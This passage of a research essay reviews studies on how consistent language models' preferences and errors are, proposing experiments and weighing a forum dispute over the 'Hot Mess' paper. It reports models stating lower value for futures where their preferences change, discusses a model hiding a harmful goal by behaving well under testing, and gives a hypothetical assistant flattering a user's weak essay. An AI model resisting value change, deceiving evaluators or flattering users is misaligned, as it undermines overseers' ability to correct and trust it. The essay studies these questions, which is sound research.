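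The second measurement would test whether an agent's preferences depend on context. Researchers could fit the scores to the choices an agent makes alone, then check whether they still predict its choices when a watcher it knows to be harmless is behind glass, as in the test proposed for the jay. If the scores failed for agents raised with others but held for agents raised alone, social life would have made the first group's preferences depend on who is watching. If the scores held for both, the effects of company seen in ordinary behaviour might come mostly from changed expectations.

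For the third measurement, researchers would look inside the networks for separate signals of value, such as one for food and one for safety. Finding both wouldn't be enough to show competing drives, since an agent with one objective also has to keep track of food and safety. Researchers would need to change one signal, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese signal in their maze network, and check whether the other kept its influence. They would also need to show that the balance between the two shifts with the setting even when the facts about food and danger stay the same. Failing to find separate signals would also prove little, because the key-collecting network from Cape Town used the same channels for several goals.

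In Brown and Young's work, reversing the order of two training stages sometimes changed an agent's final values substantially, so a fair comparison would require the solitary and social groups to meet the same tasks in the same order. This is difficult because rivals affect what a learner encounters and when. Researchers could partly solve this by training the social group first, then giving each solitary agent the same sequence of foods and dangers that one of the social agents had met.

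A search found no published experiment that makes this comparison, though one may exist. The necessary methods are already available: Brown and Young's for scoring preferences, Weis and colleagues' for varying an agent's partners, and Mini and colleagues' for editing value signals. Small networks like those in these studies would be enough for a first attempt.

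## How consistent the goals of current language models are

Two studies measured different kinds of consistency in language models, and their results seem to disagree. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured stated preferences and found that more capable models rank outcomes more consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same task, and found that the longer models reason, the less consistent their mistakes become. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, and neither directly shows whether it has one objective or several.

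### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the models would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate how often each model chose one outcome over another.

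They then gave each outcome x a utility with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse 84% of the time. Brown and Young's scores for maze agents work in much the same way, except that here the values of some outcomes can be less certain than others.

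The fitted utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. Circular preferences also became rarer. In the largest models, they appeared in less than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As models became more capable, the utility they assigned to a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The same happened when models had to supply the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average utility of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

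One result, however, suggests that models' goals may be inconsistent over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and a larger sum later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then slowly. The fit was better in more capable models. Suppose a model divides a payment's value by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in months. It values $1,000 in 24 months at $172 and $1,500 in 30 months at $214, so it chooses to wait for the larger sum. After 24 months, the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,500 is six months away, which reduces its value to $682, so the model takes the $1,000. The jay's switch from shelter to food is the same kind of reversal. Mazeika and colleagues offered only choices between an immediate payment and a later one, so they didn't test whether models reverse their choices as the payments get closer.

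### Do forced choices create the preferences they measure?

If a model always picks the first option, its choices are not evidence of its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, so they assign such a model a 50% preference for each outcome and equal utilities. They interpret answers that depend on order as a way of expressing indifference.

Earlier work gives this some support. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes order effects partly to uncertainty between the leading answers. When asked whether more than one answer could be highly probable, models answered yes in over 94% of the cases where order had mattered. But those questions had correct answers, so the uncertainty was about facts, which is different from indifference between two outcomes.

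Incomplete preferences could also explain this, since a model that had them, like John Wentworth's pizza committee, would still have to pick "A" or "B" somehow. As with the committee, adding a small bonus to one option would help distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference, because only an indifferent model should reliably choose that option in either order.

Wording seems to be less of a problem, at least for the two models that Mazeika and colleagues checked most closely. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions in seven languages, with typos, with different phrasings and labels, and after long passages about software. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions.

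The lack of a neutral option is a more serious problem. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality when it could give a neutral answer, and ranked countries only when the researchers removed that option.

The way Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates may also magnify a slight bias. They fit the utility of saving N people from a country with the curve

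U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a but b differs by d, the model is indifferent when the numbers of lives are in the ratio e^(d/a). With d = 0.46, the ratio is about 1.6 to 1 if a = 1, but about 10 to 1 if a = 0.2. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of lives. A more direct test would be to offer GPT-4o a choice between ten American lives and one Japanese life, with a neutral answer available.

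### Small improvements that lower an option's rank

More recent models had mixed results on a harder test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, the versions might range from a law that bans all criticism of the government to one that protects such criticism everywhere. They had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that chooses a fairly free press over the discovery of a new species should also choose a freer press over that discovery.

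When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They were much less consistent when they compared each version with unrelated statements. A model's chance of choosing the outcome rose or stayed the same with each improvement in only 59.5% of cases. This share ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

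Some of these reversals create cycles that a trader could exploit. A model might prefer the fifth version to the fourth, the fourth to the new species, and the new species to the fifth.

The average score makes the models look more erratic than they are, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions makes the whole sequence fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 8.3% chance of going the wrong way, only about 59.5% of the sequences would pass. The test also compares outcomes that are close in value. Cycles should be rarer among outcomes that differ as much in value as a kayak, a fall in poverty and an asteroid strike, so the result below 1% in *Utility Engineering* doesn't necessarily conflict with this one.

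High scores should also be read with caution, because a flat sequence passes, so a model that ignored every improvement would score 100%. Opus 4.6's choices changed notably little from the worst version to the best.

| Model | Sequences without a dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
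| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most consistent, which is evidence against the claim that consistency simply grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one might make its values more consistent. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, but it helped Nemotron and Opus only slightly and made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

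Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on questions about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. That would fit the idea that a language model learns many human perspectives, but it doesn't show that these perspectives act as separate drives.

### Stated preferences and effort

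Someone might say every year that they care more about pandas than tigers and never give money to save either. Their stated preference is stable, but it doesn't guide what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models.

Utilities fitted to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so by this measure the models were very consistent. The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving people or animals it favoured, and others low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing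 the sponsor's promise.

| First prompt compared with second | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A result of 50% means the difference between the prompts had no effect. The figure for preferred outcomes has a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was small. Asking the models for more effort did improve their work, so they weren't already doing their best. Larger differences in utility didn't increase the effect, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

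If these utilities were a model's single objective, a model that believed the promise should have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked highly. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, but they didn't simply ignore what it would fund, because their work got worse when the outcome was harmful. Companies train models not to assist with harm, and a response to signs of harm looks more like a drive tied to certain situations than a general ranking that guides all of a model's work.

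Mazeika and colleagues did find some connection between fitted utilities and answers to open questions. On questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still stated preferences. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Preferences may therefore affect what a model recommends more than how well it performs. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models because of cost, and they accept that preferences might guide behaviour in settings they didn't try.

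*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. This fits an agent that protects its goal, but it is again only a stated preference. Mazeika and colleagues add that it doesn't show that current models resist having their values changed.

### Measuring inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, asked a different question. When a model fails, does it fail in the same way every time? They divided its error into two parts:

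error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual results spread around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that alternates between 8 and 12 has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 100%. A model that alternates between 11 and 13 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so its error-incoherence is 20%.

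For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this calculation based on probabilities. For programming, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models usually made at least 30 attempts at each task.

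Models' error-incoherence rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though both were about equally accurate.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they had more chances to catch their mistakes. Combining several attempts helped more. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts combined, while bias stayed the same.

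In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. A larger model can have higher error-incoherence without making more random mistakes, because the measure is the share of error that comes from variance. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has 1 and 2, the large model has half the variance. Its error-incoherence is still higher, at 67% rather than 40%, because squared bias fell proportionally more than variance.

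Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Here too, bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. They take this as a sign that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

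### The dispute over "incoherence"

The forum writer RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to drawing such conclusions from a ratio. A model with tiny errors could have almost 100% error-incoherence and still be extremely good at pursuing goals, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the small networks in the imitation experiment missed the target because they couldn't reach it, so their failure is little evidence of what a capable system would aim at.

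RobertM points to Gemma 3, another family of models in the paper, whose error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that incoherence rose with size or intelligence in two of the three main settings, the imitation experiment and a survey in which people ranked machines, animals, people and organisations by intelligence and, separately, by coherence. The survey records people's impressions, so it adds little evidence about how AI systems behave.

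Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the relationship with size is complex, and apologised for a hasty blog post about the paper, which the team then revised. Another reply on the team's behalf suggested calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency". The abstract on the conference page for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", but the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

The finding about reasoning length has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one. If only one wrong answer to a question seems plausible at first, mistakes would tend to be the same after short reasoning and vary more after long reasoning. The pattern would then come from the question rather than from how models pursue goals.

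A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that a measure like this could count deliberate randomness as incoherence. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a clever opponent, for example, is to choose at random. This doesn't undermine the results of Hägele and colleagues, because the tasks they scored had clear targets. But their method can't simply be carried over to agents with rivals, whose unpredictability may serve a single objective.

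RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about a model that hides a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein expects the goal to appear as bias, since the model would consistently produce an outcome its designers didn't want. RobertM answers that the model would behave well while researchers measured it, so they would count only its ordinary mistakes. I think RobertM is right about any model that can recognise a test. Sohl-Dickstein's classification works only if the measurements include situations where the model acts on its hidden goal.

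### Random error and competing drives

The variance in a model's answers is not evidence of whether it has one objective or competing drives. Suppose an assistant has two drives, to be honest and to please the user, and a user shows it a weak essay. If the user says a stranger wrote it, the assistant calls it weak in all 30 attempts. If the user proudly claims to have written it, the assistant calls it excellent in all 30. Its answers don't vary within either setting, so its error-incoherence is 0. Someone who looked only at the second setting might conclude that the assistant had a single wrong goal.

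Suppose another assistant's only goal is to add up a long column of figures correctly, but it makes a mistake at a different place each time. Its errors could be almost entirely variance despite that single goal. These cases differ in how behaviour changes across settings.

| | The same task repeated | A new setting with the same relevant facts | Many attempts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Results scatter | The scatter has no systematic link to the setting | Random errors tend to cancel |
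| Competing drives | Results may be stable or scattered | Results shift towards the drive that the setting strengthens | The effect of the setting remains |
| One consistent wrong goal | The model aims at the same wrong outcome | The aim stays the same | The wrong aim remains |

Competing drives can also look random. If an observer watched the child choose between juice and a friendly adult in only one room, they couldn't tell whether two drives were competing or one drive was unreliable.

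The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes tests for sorting a language model's failures by cause. Researchers could repeat an important instruction just before the model acts. If that fixed the failure, the model had probably lost track of the instruction during a long task. They could also give the model a chance to ask for information, which would fix failures caused by not checking. Failures that remained after both changes might come from badly set values or from two principles in conflict. The writer expects lost instructions to explain most failures that come with long reasoning, but hasn't run the tests.

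The reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found seem to be more than random noise. The models were set to give their most likely answer, and they usually chose the same option decisively each time. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may trigger a response to how the options are framed. Shard theory predicts this kind of dependence on context, but a model could also react to an irrelevant word without having any drive connected to it. The reversals would be evidence for competing drives only if they followed a pattern, such as concern for freedom gaining influence in every prompt that mentions the police.

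### Human text, reward and other agents

The consistency these studies measured could come from several stages of training. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. A result from Ajayi and colleagues also suggests that training text matters. The version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text had the lowest score for avoiding dips, but its choices followed the order of the seven versions in a statistically reliable way in 87.4% of cases, compared with 79.1% for the later version without reasoning. A broad sense of which outcomes are better may therefore come largely from human writing. However, this comparison covers only one model, and the researchers scored the earlier version from its probabilities rather than its answers, which could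 make tiny dips more common.

Language models learn from text written by people who lived among other people, so they may inherit preferences that social life helped to shape. Learning from this text is different from learning while other agents react to what the model does. Later training by reward adds further influences. None of these studies compared models trained with other learners to similar models trained without them.

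To run the proposed comparison of solitary and social agents on language models, researchers could train copies of one model in Piche and colleagues' bargaining games, some against partners that also learn and others against fixed programs. They could then use the seven-version test to check whether the stated preferences of the copies with learning partners had become more consistent. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition would show whether those preferences had begun to affect how hard the copies worked.
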